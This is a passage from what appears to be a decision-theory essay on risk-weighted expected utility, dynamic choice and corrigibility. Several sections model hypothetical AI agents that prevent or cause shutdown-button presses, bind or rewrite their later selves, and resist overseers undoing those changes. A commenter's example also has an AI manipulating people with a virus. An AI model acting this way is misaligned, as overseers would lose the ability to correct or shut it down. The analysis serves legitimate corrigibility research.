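The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, since both send the courier north and NS has the higher expected utility. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, because SS pays 0.1 more whoever wins. By the same reasoning, it must prefer SN to SS and NN to SN, so its preferences form a cycle.

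A risk-weighted version of sane pure bets doesn't avoid this, as the last column shows. NS is worth −0.1 + 0.9² = 0.71 and NN is worth 0.1² = 0.01, so the first preference stays, and so does the corresponding one between SN and SS. Weak indifference compares the payoffs within each outcome of the war, where no risk remains, so r has no effect. The cycle appears for any strictly increasing r if the fee is less than r(0.9) − r(0.1).

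An actual REU agent has transitive preferences, so it has no cycle. It satisfies the risk-weighted form of sane pure bets and violates weak indifference, just as an EU maximizer satisfies the original form and violates weak indifference. With r(p) = p², the agent would pay the courier up to 0.8 to influence the war in favour of its bet, the same limit as for an EU maximizer. With r(p) = √p, the limit is about 0.63.

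A commenter on the post compared visiting Northland to acting in a way that looks dangerous and will probably get the agent shut down, and betting on Northland to starting large projects that pay off only if the agent keeps running. The commenter also questioned whether sane pure bets is desirable. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful trials or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. If neither plan has any real chance of getting the shutdown button pressed, sane pure bets may require the AI to choose the virus.

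Audere also applies the result to the correction of Soares and colleagues. That correction makes an EU maximizer indifferent to the button, so it must violate sane pure bets. Such an agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. The matched coin flip has the same defect because it also makes up for whatever the agent loses on the bet after a press, so every REU agent with that correction would accept the bet too.

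### Redescribing the agent as an expected utility maximizer

The results of Soares and colleagues are about EU maximizers, so they don't obviously apply to REU agents. They might apply under Pettigrew's redescription, which treats an REU agent as an EU maximizer over finer-grained outcomes. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it, so receiving £50 from a safe option is a different outcome from receiving £50 from a risky one.

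Each outcome's new utility is its original utility multiplied by the ratio of its rank-dependent weight to its probability. In Buchak's gamble with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the agent with r(p) = p² has weights of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16. The multipliers are therefore 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, and the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their ordinary expected value is 4.14, the same as the gamble's REU.

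Pettigrew finds these multipliers natural. A risk-avoidant agent values the worst outcome more when it comes from a gamble that might have paid better, and values the best outcome less when it got that outcome by luck. Buchak objected that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, so utilities should attach only to ends. Pettigrew replies that people already care about how outcomes come about, for instance whether a death was their own doing. The agent can use the utility of an outcome received for certain as the reference point for calculating the rest.

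Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's method gives a consistent assignment, which she had doubted was possible. She still objects that the new utilities depend on the arbitrary zero of the old scale.

| Original utilities | New utility of the worst outcome | Of the middle outcome | Of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

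All three rows represent the same preferences among gambles, but they rank the finer outcomes differently. This is a good objection to treating the new utilities as a description of what the agent wants, though not to using them to calculate what it will do.

Other philosophers would restrict redescription or ban it. John Broome suggested distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees, pointing out that an agent might irrationally prefer one anyway. That possibility matters for artificial agents, since training might well produce odd preferences.

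Even if we accept the redescription, the theorems about EU maximizers still don't apply, because they require the utilities of running and shutdown to stay the same whichever option the agent chooses. After redescription, those utilities depend on the odds. In the database example with r(p) = p², shutdown is worth 60 − 10q and running is worth 36(1 − q) on average. Raising the press probability q from 0.1 to 0.3 makes shutdown, the better branch, more likely, but it lowers the value of shutdown from 59 to 57 and the value of running from 32.4 to 25.2. The total falls from 35.06 to 34.74, as it did before the redescription.

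Trajectories in Thornley's framework already include the agent's actions, so Pettigrew's finer outcomes fit into it. But with these outcomes, shutdown after Prevent has a different utility from shutdown after Leave, so the agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation instead of Better Chances, and the First Theorem still doesn't apply.

Redescription does suggest another kind of payment for shutdown. When running yields 100 or 0 with equal probability, no fixed payment makes the agent with r(p) = p² indifferent to the button, but a payment that falls as the probability q of a press rises can. If the payment is 50 − 25q, the agent values its situation at 25 for every q. However, the designer would have to know both r and the probability the agent assigns to a press under each option, whereas the matched coin flip requires neither.

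### Ignoring how long the agent will run

Risk weighting does not avoid the Second and Third Theorems, because REU agents have complete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up Completeness. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has ordinary preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, so it chooses between trajectories of different lengths at random.

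With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality. It applies to two options that have the same set of possible trajectory lengths. If one option is better given some length and at least as good given every other, the agent chooses it, regardless of how likely each option makes each length. This is close to weak indifference, with the time of shutdown as the event.

For example, suppose an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it gets one paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of two more at the second. If it resists, it gets none at the first step but has a 90% chance of two at the second.

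| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| r(p) = p² | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| r(p) = √p | 1.63 | 1.90 |
| Paperclips if shut down early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shut down later | 3 | 2 |

All three ordinary agents resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because it gets one more paperclip that way whenever the shutdown comes.

Neutrality sometimes leaves a choice open, so Thornley also derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent calculates an option's expected utility given each length, then adds these up without weighting each one by the length's probability. The derivation assumes the standard axioms within each length, including Independence, which REU agents violate.

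REU could still replace EU within each length. The agent would calculate an option's REU given each length and add the results. This rule satisfies Neutrality for any r, since raising one term without lowering any other raises the sum. Thornley's derivation would need some repair, particularly the proof that training a single indifference fixes how much utility at one length counts against utility at another, because that proof uses expected utility within each length.

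The database example shows which part of such an agent's reasoning keeps it from tampering with the button. Suppose pressing the button leads to the shorter trajectory, worth 50, and continuing to run leads to the longer one, worth 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

| Press probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 59 | 57 | 55 |
| r(p) = p² | 35.06 | 34.74 | 36.5 |
| EU within each length, then added | 110 | 110 | 110 |
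| r(p) = p² within each length, then added | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Changing r alters the value in every row but doesn't make it constant. Ignoring the probabilities of the two lengths makes it constant, with or without risk weighting. If tampering involves any loss, both neutral agents strictly prefer Leave. With no loss, they would be indifferent and might tamper at random, but Thornley expects tampering to use up at least a little time, energy or computing power in almost every case. In the Northland problem, an agent that adds the two payoffs values NN and SS at 1.0 and NS and SN at 0.8. It never pays the courier's fee, and it avoids the cycle by giving up sane pure bets.

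This works only if the press probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. A risk-avoidant agent is especially attracted to options that rule out a press, and Neutrality doesn't cover a choice between such an option and Leave. Thornley replies that a competent agent will never be completely certain about when it will shut down, because if it were, no later evidence could change its mind.

Risk weighting within each length would make the agent cautious about its work but not about being shut down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if people let it continue. They let it continue with probability 99% after honest work and 1% after theft. An ordinary agent with r(p) = p² values honesty at about 99 and theft at about 2. Its neutral counterpart steals, because theft leaves it a dollar richer whether or not people shut it down.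 Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a real disadvantage, but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft.

The choice of r does affect how much an agent would give up to influence the shutdown button in cases that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent's last step will be worth $0 or $3. If it is worth $3, there is an 80% chance that people shut the agent down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only in the $3 case, cutting that chance to 20%. Given that the agent reaches its last step, building the robot raises the probability that the step is worth $3 from 17% to 44%. If the robot is free, every neutral agent builds it. A neutral EU maximizer would give up at most about $0.42 of its earlier earnings for the robot, compared with $0.25 for the agent with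 r(p) = p² and $0.39 for the one with r(p) = √p. In Thornley's more realistic version, the robot costs $1, and none of them builds it.

Cases like this also show that neutral agents violate Independence even if they maximize expected utility within each trajectory length. The main objection to REU, that agents who violate Independence can choose badly over a series of decisions, therefore also applies to agents that satisfy Neutrality+. Thornley acknowledges that a neutral agent might change its own preferences to avoid money pumps, but expects this to be difficult and use up resources. The agent would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

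## Briggs's objection that such agents follow dominated plans

In a single choice, an REU maximizer never takes an option if another one is better in every state. Over a series of choices, however, it can follow a plan that leaves it worse off, whatever happens, than another available plan would have, even though each step seemed best at the time. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty a dynamic choice problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes as a series of choices that serves one's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

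The objection is older than Buchak's theory. In the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond and others used it against anyone whose preferences violate the Sure-Thing Principle. Briggs directed it at REU maximizers in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), and Buchak replied the same year.

### The Allais tickets

Briggs's example is a version of Allais's lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. L1 gives 1000 units of utility whichever ticket is drawn. L2 gives 0 on ticket 1, 2000 on tickets 2 to 11, and 1000 on the other 89. Rhoda is an REU maximizer with r(p) = p², and Eulalie is an EU maximizer.

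Before the draw, Rhoda values L2 at 0.99² × 1000 + 0.1² × 1000 = 990.1, so she prefers L1, which is worth 1000. If she learns that the ticket is among 1 to 11, L1 is still worth 1000, but L2 becomes a ten-in-eleven chance of 2000. She values that at (10/11)² × 2000, or about 1,653, so she now prefers L2. If she learns instead that the ticket is among 12 to 100, both lotteries pay 1000 and she is indifferent between them.

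The preference reverses because the weights change. Compared with L1, L2 loses 1000 on one ticket and gains 1000 on ten. Before the draw, the losing ticket has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 and the ten winning tickets together have a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, so the losing ticket counts about twice as much as the ten winning ones. Once the other 89 tickets are ruled out, the losing ticket has a weight of 0.17 and the winning tickets together have a weight of 0.83.

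Eulalie prefers L2 both before the draw, when she values it at 1,090, and after learning that the ticket is among 1 to 11, when she values it at about 1,818. Its advantage before the draw is 90, which is its later advantage of about 818 multiplied by the 11% chance that she learns this. The two advantages are related in this way for any EU maximizer, so they have the same sign.

Briggs also gives an everyday case. A person can pledge to volunteer at an animal shelter, and a friend will donate in return. There is an 89% chance that the shelter never calls, which leaves just the donation, worth 1. There is a 10% chance of an excellent day with the animals, worth 10, and a 1% chance of a bite, worth −10. Briggs sets the value of not pledging at 0 and concludes that a person with r(p) = p² will not pledge. This is a mistake, because the pledge is worth 0.87 to that person.

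The example works if not pledging is worth 0.9. The person then declines, but would rather have pledged if they learned that the shelter will call (6.5 against 0.9) or if they learned that it won't (1 against 0.9). They can know this in advance and still decline because they don't know whether the shelter will call.

### Three ways to plan, and two problems

What Rhoda does over time depends on how she plans as well as on what she prefers. Decision theorists distinguish three rules:

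- Naive choice: at each point, she takes the first step of whichever plan she now likes best, without asking whether she will carry out the rest.
- Sophisticated choice: she predicts what she will prefer at the last choice, treats that prediction as fixed, and works backwards to the present. This method is called backward induction.
- Resolute choice: she picks a plan at the outset and keeps to it, even if she would later prefer to do something else.

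The resolute plan is usually the one the agent likes best at the start, though Buchak also allows it to be a compromise among the agent's preferences at different times.

In Briggs's Problem 1, Rhoda first chooses between L1 and L2+, which is L2 with a bonus of 1 on every ticket. After the draw, she learns whether the ticket is among 1 to 11. If it is, and she chose L1, she may swap L1 for L2, but she doesn't get the bonus.

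| Plan in Problem 1 | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 | Rhoda's value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take L1 and keep it | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Take L1, then swap | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 990.1 |
| Take L2+ | 1 | 2001 | 1001 | 991.1 |

Naive Rhoda takes L1, intending to keep it. If the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, she changes her mind and swaps. Together, her choices give the second row, which is worse than the third on every ticket, so naive choice fails here.

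Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that taking L1 would lead to the swap and leave her with the second row, so she takes L2+. Resolute Rhoda takes L1 and turns down the swap. Neither follows a dominated plan.

In Problem 2, Rhoda is offered a bonus of 1 to learn whether the ticket's number is from 1 to 11 before she chooses between L1 and L2. If she declines, she chooses without the information or the bonus.

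| Plan in Problem 2 | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 | Rhoda's value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, then take L1 | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |
| Accept, then take L2 | 1 | 2001 | 1001 | 991.1 |
| Decline and take L1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Decline and take L2 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 990.1 |

This time the sophisticated chooser follows a dominated plan. She predicts that she would take L2 if she learned that the ticket was among 1 to 11, so accepting the information is worth only 991.1 to her. She therefore declines it and takes L1 for a sure 1000, although she could have had a sure 1001 by accepting the information and taking L1 whatever she learned. She would forgo any bonus below 9.9 for the same reason.

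Resolute Rhoda accepts the bonus and takes L1. Naive Rhoda also accepts, intending to take L1, but takes L2 if the ticket is from 1 to 11. Before the draw she would have considered this plan worse than a plain L1, but no other plan beats it on every ticket. Eulalie has no difficulty with either problem, since she always wants L2 and takes the bonus.

In the lecture notes *Lecture 5*, Briggs (2014) gives an early version of both problems and attributes both to naive choice, which is right only for Problem 1. Briggs corrects this in a review of Buchak's book by linking the avoidance of information to sophisticated choice. Of the three rules, only resolute choice avoids a dominated plan in both problems.

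### Whether the better plan is available

Buchak sets out Briggs's argument in two premises:

1. REU theory sometimes permits an agent to choose a plan that is dominated by another available plan.
2. Choosing such a plan is irrational.

Buchak argues that the better plan, accepting the information and then taking L1, isn't available to sophisticated Rhoda in Problem 2. When she decides about the information, she can't yet choose between the lotteries, and once she has declined the information, she can't go back and accept it. She can therefore never choose the plan as a whole. Similarly, buying a baseball ticket with a dollar-off coupon is better than buying one without, wherever you sit, but somebody who has no coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price.

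Briggs replies that a plan can be available even if nobody can choose all of it at once. Rhoda can carry out the better plan by accepting the information and then taking L1 if the ticket turns out to be among 1 to 11.

Buchak replies that this answer doesn't fit the reasons for being sophisticated. On one view of agency, a person is a series of "time-slices", each of which makes its own decisions. I can influence my future self by setting up rewards and penalties, removing options, or cultivating a wish to honour past plans, but I can't choose for it any more than I can choose for a friend. This view makes sense of treating my later choices as fixed, but it implies that my options are only what I can decide now.

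On the other view, the agent is the whole person over time, and that person can choose whole plans. But then it is odd to treat one's own later choices as somebody else's, and resolute choice is the natural rule. Buchak doesn't say which view is right. She says that neither view supports both sophisticated choice and the claim that the better plan is available, and that EU theorists need an account that supports both.

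Hedden (2012) also defended the time-slice view, arguing in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions instead of ordinary actions. He used this claim to rebut money-pump arguments in general. Buchak cites his later statement that a person's options are the decisions they can make now.

In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed (2016) offers nearly the account that Buchak asks for. He holds that an act is available, roughly, if wanting to do it would have been enough to make you do it. Rhoda confidently predicts that she will take L2, but she could still take L1, just as God's foreknowledge of a choice wouldn't make it any less a choice. Sophisticated choosers set aside the options they won't take, and Ahmed thinks Buchak mistakenly treats those options as unavailable.

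Ahmed supports this with one of Buchak's own examples. Charlie prefers one glass of wine to none, and none to two, but after one glass he will want a second. If he is sophisticated, he doesn't drink at all. Yet if he could fix the number of glasses in advance, he would choose one. Buchak thinks a sophisticated chooser can justify this difference only by saying that stopping at one glass isn't really an option when he chooses glass by glass. Ahmed's explanation is simpler. The first glass changes what Charlie wants, so he foresees that he won't stop at one, even though he could.

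This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "available". Nothing prevents Rhoda from taking L1 except that she would rather have L2. But Buchak has a second defence that doesn't depend on what "available" means.

### Rhoda as two people

Suppose two different people, each with Rhoda's preferences, make the two decisions in Problem 2. Earlier Rhoda decides whether to accept the information, knowing nothing about the ticket. Later Rhoda chooses a lottery, knowing that the ticket is among 1 to 11. Each cell in the table lists the value to earlier Rhoda first and the value to later Rhoda second.

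| | Later Rhoda would take L1 | Later Rhoda would take L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Rhoda accepts the information | 1001, 1001 | 991.1, 1653.9 |
| Earlier Rhoda declines it and takes L1 | 1000, 1000 | 1000, 1000 |

Later Rhoda prefers L2 if she gets to choose. Earlier Rhoda knows this, so she declines the information, and each of them gets 1000. Both would have preferred the top left cell. Game theorists are used to results in which each player does the best she can given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than they needed to be. The usual view is that this is unfortunate but neither player is irrational. Buchak says that if a person really is a series of time-slices, we should think the same about sophisticated Rhoda.

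A minority of philosophers consider such players irrational, but they usually also believe that separate people can decide on a joint plan and each do their part. For one person, the equivalent is resolute choice, and a resolute Rhoda doesn't decline the bonus. Buchak therefore concludes that a rational Rhoda has done nothing wrong on either view.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes sophisticated choice as the non-cooperative solution to a game between successive selves, and the philosopher Edward McClennen's conception of resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement among them. According to the paper, the non-cooperative solution is credible, but it is doubtful whether people are psychologically able to carry out the cooperative one. The paper nevertheless aims for undominated plans, and counts paying to avoid information as a clear case of a dominated one.

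Ahmed's point about availability doesn't defeat the analogy with two people. Each player could have acted differently, so the better pair of acts was available to them in Ahmed's sense, yet most game theorists wouldn't call either player irrational. A more serious weakness is that the two Rhodas are not much like ordinary players with conflicting interests, because they agree on which payoff is better whatever ticket comes up and disagree only about which gamble to take.

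### Whether following a dominated plan is irrational

Briggs gives two reasons for the second premise. Choosing a dominated plan is internally irrational, because Rhoda chooses something that is worse by her own standards. It is also externally irrational, because it frustrates the aim of choosing whatever has the best consequences.

Buchak accepts both reasons and agrees that naive Rhoda is irrational in Problem 1, and that sophisticated Rhoda would be irrational in Problem 2 if the better plan were available to her. But she denies that preferences like Rhoda's, which call for sophisticated or resolute choice, are irrational. They would lead a naive chooser to follow a dominated plan, but that may be a reason not to choose naively.

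Briggs's two reasons for faulting Rhoda's choice don't automatically apply to her preferences. In Problem 2, she prefers a sure 1001 to a sure 1000, as anybody would, so she doesn't prefer the dominated plan. Buchak says that to show her preferences are themselves defective, one would have to assume that her preferences among plans depend partly on what she would do if she were naive, and there is no reason to assume this.

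The distinction is fair, and it resolves Problem 1. It helps less with Problem 2, where Rhoda uses sophisticated choice, as her preferences supposedly require, and still does worse on every ticket. For Problem 2, Buchak has to rely on the two-person analogy or recommend resolute choice.

Ahmed thinks something is wrong with Rhoda's preferences even before she pays anything. Before the draw, she thinks that learning about the ticket would be bad for her, but she also knows that once she has learned about it, she will be glad she did, or at worst indifferent. She will have learned only the information itself, and Ahmed doesn't see how that could rationally change her mind about whether it was worth having.

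Buchak's explanation, which Ahmed quotes from her book, is that true information can mislead. If the ticket is number 1, learning that it is among 1 to 11 raises Rhoda's confidence that she holds a winning ticket under L2 from 10% to 91%, and she then makes the one choice that leaves her with almost nothing. She thinks beforehand that the information isn't worth that risk and disagrees afterwards, and Buchak holds that neither point of view is better than the other. The risk of being misled can't be the whole explanation, because Eulalie runs the same 1% risk and accepts the information. Rhoda declines it because she gives extra weight to that 1%, so the explanation will persuade only those who already think the extra weight is reasonable.

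Briggs and Buchak agree that one can't accept REU theory, accept sophisticated choice, and also hold that it is irrational to follow a plan that is dominated over time. An EU theorist gives up REU theory. A defender of REU theory must give up one of the other two, and Buchak leaves both options open. She suggests that replacing sophisticated choice with resolute choice may be the better option for anyone who thinks a person's successive selves are more closely united than separate people are.

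Despite this objection, Briggs finds costs and benefits on both sides in a review of Buchak's book. The other main cost of REU theory is that the parts of a gamble have no stable value of their own. Briggs also suggests treating REU theory as a supplement to EU theory, useful at a different level of idealization. Elsewhere, Briggs considers letting Rhoda change her risk function after she learns about the ticket.

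### Acting against one's own preference

Resolute choice answers Briggs's objection only if it is rational. The usual objection to it concerns the moment when Rhoda knows that the ticket is among 1 to 11 and is supposed to take L1. Either she still prefers L2, and so acts against her own preference, or she has come to prefer L1, and so no longer has the preferences that Buchak set out to defend. Gustafsson (2022) devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to the case against resolute choice, and claims that there is a compelling money pump against people who violate Independence.

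Thoma accepts that Rhoda would be acting against a preference but denies that this has to be irrational. The argument, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), concerns an agent who pays a small fee before a draw to bind herself to the choice she currently prefers. Rhoda would likewise pay up to 9.9 to bind herself to L1, although she could have kept the fee and taken L1 later. Thoma asks what such an agent's ends are supposed to be and considers two answers.

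Perhaps gambles matter to her in their own right, so that getting the gamble she prefers is one of her ends. Then paying the fee serves her ends, given what she prefers before the draw, and taking L2 would serve them if she were free to choose afterward, so neither act is irrational. But this answer would undermine almost every general principle of choice. Someone might want certainty so badly that they preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble that was better in every state, and we could not call them irrational.

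Perhaps, instead, Rhoda cares only about outcomes and values gambles just as means to them. In that case paying the fee is irrational, because it leaves her with a worse outcome on every ticket. But she also no longer has to follow her preferences between gambles. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that cares only about how many cookies it eats, and asks whether it should give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. Either answer seems fine. If rationality is this permissive, Rhoda may take L1 after the draw even though she prefers L2. She would then avoid the loss without becoming an EU maximizer.

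So neither answer lets the argument show both that Rhoda is irrational and that she must change her preferences to fix this. Thoma's criticism of Hammond's older argument is much like Buchak's complaint that Briggs combines two views of agency. Hammond required agents to be sophisticated and to choose over time exactly as they would if they settled the whole plan at the start. With some technical assumptions, these two requirements imply EU. But the first makes sense if the agent should be guided by her preferences among the gambles still open to her, and the second if she should be guided by her preferences among the gambles that were open at the start.

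Thoma, however, sides with Briggs and Ahmed on whether the better plan is available. Only the agent's sophistication prevents her from following it, and if outcomes are all that matter, the agent has no obligation to be sophisticated.

Thoma's second answer also weakens Ahmed's comparison with Charlie. After one glass, Charlie's preferences about outcomes change. He now prefers two glasses to one, so he can't stop without acting against what he wants. Rhoda wants as high a payoff as possible throughout, and learning about the ticket changes only which gamble she would rather take to get it. Keeping to the plan is therefore less demanding for her than for Charlie.

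The drawback is that REU no longer determines what Rhoda should do at each moment. Thoma reads Buchak as holding that only outcomes matter in themselves, so the second answer is the relevant one. If that answer is correct, Rhoda may rationally choose L1 even when L2 has the higher REU. Buchak could reply that REU still ranks whole plans at the outset, but she would then be committed to resolute choice and would have to give up sophisticated choice, which she wanted to keep as an option.

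Recent work has turned to related violations of the same principle. In *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency*, Bradley and Stefansson (2025) return to the debate, taking up the hypothesis that people who violate the principle care about chances for their own sake. Someone might, for example, want two friends to have a fair chance at a prize. This resembles Thoma's first answer, and Thoma had already worried that if chances can matter in themselves, a higher chance of something good may not always be worth more than a lower one.

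Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people who care whether they know the odds will, under general conditions, give up for no gain what they could have kept for free. Unlike Problem 2, their argument does not assume that an agent would choose rationally after having chosen irrationally. Sophisticated Rhoda relies on that assumption because she declines the information based on what she expects to do after accepting it, and by her own reckoning accepting it would be a mistake.

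Their money pump targets people who are averse to ambiguity, which Rhoda is not. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on red than on blue. Rhoda assigns an exact probability to everything, and if she gives blue a probability of one third, she values a bet of 100 on either red or blue at 11.1.

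## How the agent's way of planning changes what it does to the button

In Briggs's problems, Rhoda loses at most a small bonus because of how she plans. If the news that changes her mind is whether people have pressed a shutdown button, the same preferences can lead her to tamper with the button.

Suppose an agent has done work worth 1000. Its operators usually shut it down at the end of the day, which saves the work, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.89 to a shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the agent learns this and then chooses between two plans. The safe plan is to hand over the work as it is, for 1000. The bold plan is to rebuild it, with a 10/11 chance of doubling its value and a 1/11 chance of destroying it. This has the same structure as the Allais tickets, with a press replacing tickets 12 to 100. The agent can also tamper with the button beforehand, lowering the probability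 of a press to 0.8 or raising it to 1.

| Option | Press probability | r(p) = p², safe plan | r(p) = p², bold plan | EU, bold plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.8 | 1000 | 997.0 | 1163.6 |
| Leave | 0.89 | 1000 | 990.1 | 1090 |
| Cause | 1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

An EU maximizer wants the bold plan both before and after it learns about the button, so it chooses Prevent however it plans. An agent with r(p) = √p does the same. Like Rhoda, an agent with r(p) = p² prefers the safe option at the start. Once it knows that nobody has pressed the button, it values the bold plan at about 1,653 and prefers that instead.

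A sophisticated agent with this risk function foresees the switch. It treats the bold plan as settled, so it compares 997.0, 990.1 and 1000, and chooses Cause. It would choose Cause even if tampering lowered its utility by 1, since a sure 999 is better than 990.1.

Pressing the button at a loss is a dominated plan. If the agent left the button alone and then kept to the safe plan, it would end with 1000 whether or not anybody pressed the button, whereas getting itself shut down leaves it with 999 in every case. Whether or not the better plan counts as available to a sophisticated agent, the operators lose control of their button. The agent would give up as much as 9.9 to be shut down, and what it does to bring this about might do far greater harm to other people.

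Oddly, this agent prefers running to shutdown, valuing running for certain at 1,653 and shutdown at 1,000. An agent with that preference that met all the conditions of Thornley's First Theorem would choose Prevent. This agent's V(q) dips to its lowest point at 0.891, almost exactly the press probability under Leave, so either raising or lowering the probability helps. If the agent could raise it only to 0.95, Cause would be worth 993.0 and the agent would choose Prevent. It chooses Cause only if it can raise the probability above about 0.98.

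A resolute agent with the same risk function adopts the safe plan and keeps to it. All three options are then worth 1000, so it leaves the button alone if tampering has any downside. A naive agent also leaves the button alone, because it too expects to follow the safe plan, but if nobody presses the button, it switches to the bold plan. Its operators keep control of the button, but there is an overall 1% chance that the work is destroyed, which keeping to the safe plan would have ruled out.

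So the two agents that violate Backward Induction are the only ones that don't tamper. In this case, whether a risk-avoidant agent tampers depends on whether it satisfies that condition. Thornley saw little hope in giving up the condition, and Thorstad mentions that some decision theorists reject it but doesn't challenge it.

### Where resolute choice stops protecting the button

The resolute agent leaves the button alone because the cautious plan yields 1000 for certain whether the agent keeps running or is shut down. This is the matched payment from the discussion of utility indifference, except that the agent creates the match itself by choosing the cautious plan. It will do this only while that plan looks best from the start.

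Write u for the probability that nobody presses the button. With r(p) = p², the bold plan is worth

1000 × [(1 − u/11)² + (10u/11)²],

which is more than 1000 when u is above 22/101, or about 0.218. If tampering can bring the press probability below about 0.78, the resolute agent therefore plans from the outset to prevent the press and go bold. At a press probability of 0.7 that plan is worth 1020.6, so the agent would give up as much as 20.6 for it. At 0.5 it would give up 117.8, and to remove the chance of a press altogether, 652.9.

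The three rules also agree when people rarely press the button. If the press probability starts at 0.01, the bold plan is best both before and after the agent learns more, so the agent has no change of mind to foresee, resist or overlook. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with r(p) = p² would all give up as much as 14.8 to remove that 1% chance, compared with 8.2 for an EU maximizer. Resolute choice makes a difference only for a shutdown that the agent thinks likely, such as a routine one at the end of the day.

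A resolute agent with a convex r also never strictly prefers Leave when tampering carries no penalty. The value of each plan is a convex function of the press probability. The agent picks the best plan, and the maximum of several convex functions is itself convex, so the earlier proof still applies. In this example, the maximum is flat at 1000 for press probabilities above 0.78, so even a tiny penalty is enough to deter tampering in that range.

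Better information can remove the flat part. Suppose the agent can test the bold plan first, and hands over the work as it stands if the test fails. Running then yields either 2000 or 1000, never less than shutdown does. For the resolute agent, Leave is now worth 1010 and Prevent is worth 1033.1, so the test that makes the agent more useful also leads it to tamper.

### Binding the later self

A sophisticated agent that expects to go bold could influence its later self in the ways Buchak describes, instead of getting itself shut down.

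An AI agent might be able to hold its later self to the safe plan in any of three ways. It could delete the credentials that the bold plan requires. It could arrange a penalty for choosing the bold plan. A penalty above 652.9 would make its later self prefer the safe plan, so the agent would never incur it. Or it could give its later self a more convex risk function. The later self would choose the safe plan only if that function gave a 10-in-11 chance a weight below one half, which for r(p) = pᵏ requires k above about 7.3. That change would be drastic, because an agent with r(p) = p⁸ gives a 90% chance of success a weight of only 0.43 and would turn down a lot of worthwhile work.

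Once the agent has bound itself to the safe plan, both branches are worth 1000 and it has no further reason to touch the button. Pressing the button would also secure 1000, so the agent picks whichever option reduces that value less. If binding reduces it by 0.5 and getting itself shut down reduces it by 1, the agent binds itself.

This seems a good outcome for the overseers, but it depends on the agent being able to restrict or rewrite its later self in a way that lasts. Suppose that, on a day when nobody presses the button, there is a 10% chance that the overseers notice the binding and remove it. If they did, the agent would go bold, so the binding is worth only 998.1 to it. It would give up as much as 1.9 to stop them removing the binding. If it couldn't stop them, it would rather give up 1 to be shut down. Even if binding itself meant giving up nothing, the agent would stay away from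 the button only if the chance of removal were below about 5%.

Thorstad summarizes the original definition of a corrigible agent as one that preserves its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves. Thornley adds in a footnote that the agent must let people modify its architecture, and must keep letting them as it modifies itself. An agent that restricts its own later choices does nearly the opposite. A restriction is of little use to the agent if its overseers can easily undo it, and takes away some of their control if they can't. An agent that can rewrite its later choices might also be able to rewrite how it responds when someone presses the shutdown button. And if it changes its own risk function, any tests of its attitude to risk before deployment no longer apply.

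The overseers could bind the agent themselves by withholding the permissions that the bold plan needs. Every REU agent in this example would then leave the button alone if tampering carried any utility penalty, whatever its risk function and however it planned. But the overseers would give up the chance of the doubled result, which an EU maximizer in charge of the work would consider a large loss. The agent wouldn't always choose this restriction for itself, either. If it could lower the press probability to 0.7, it would rather prevent the press and follow the bold plan, for 1020.6, than bind itself and get 1000.

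### Fixing the plan before the news

The agent changes its mind because it learns that nobody has pressed the button. If it had to make a binding choice between the plans before learning this, it would choose the safe plan, and a sophisticated agent would then act just like a resolute one. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 9.9 to be bound in this way if the alternative were to leave the button alone and go bold, just as Rhoda would forgo a bonus of that size to avoid information about her ticket.

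In a harmless version of the arrangement, the overseers could ask the agent to submit its plan for the evening before they decide about the button, and then run that plan without further input. If the agent loses no utility by doing this, but getting itself shut down would lose it 1 unit, it submits the safe plan and doesn't tamper. The overseers can still let the plan respond to news about the work, such as a failed backup, but it must not respond to news about the button.

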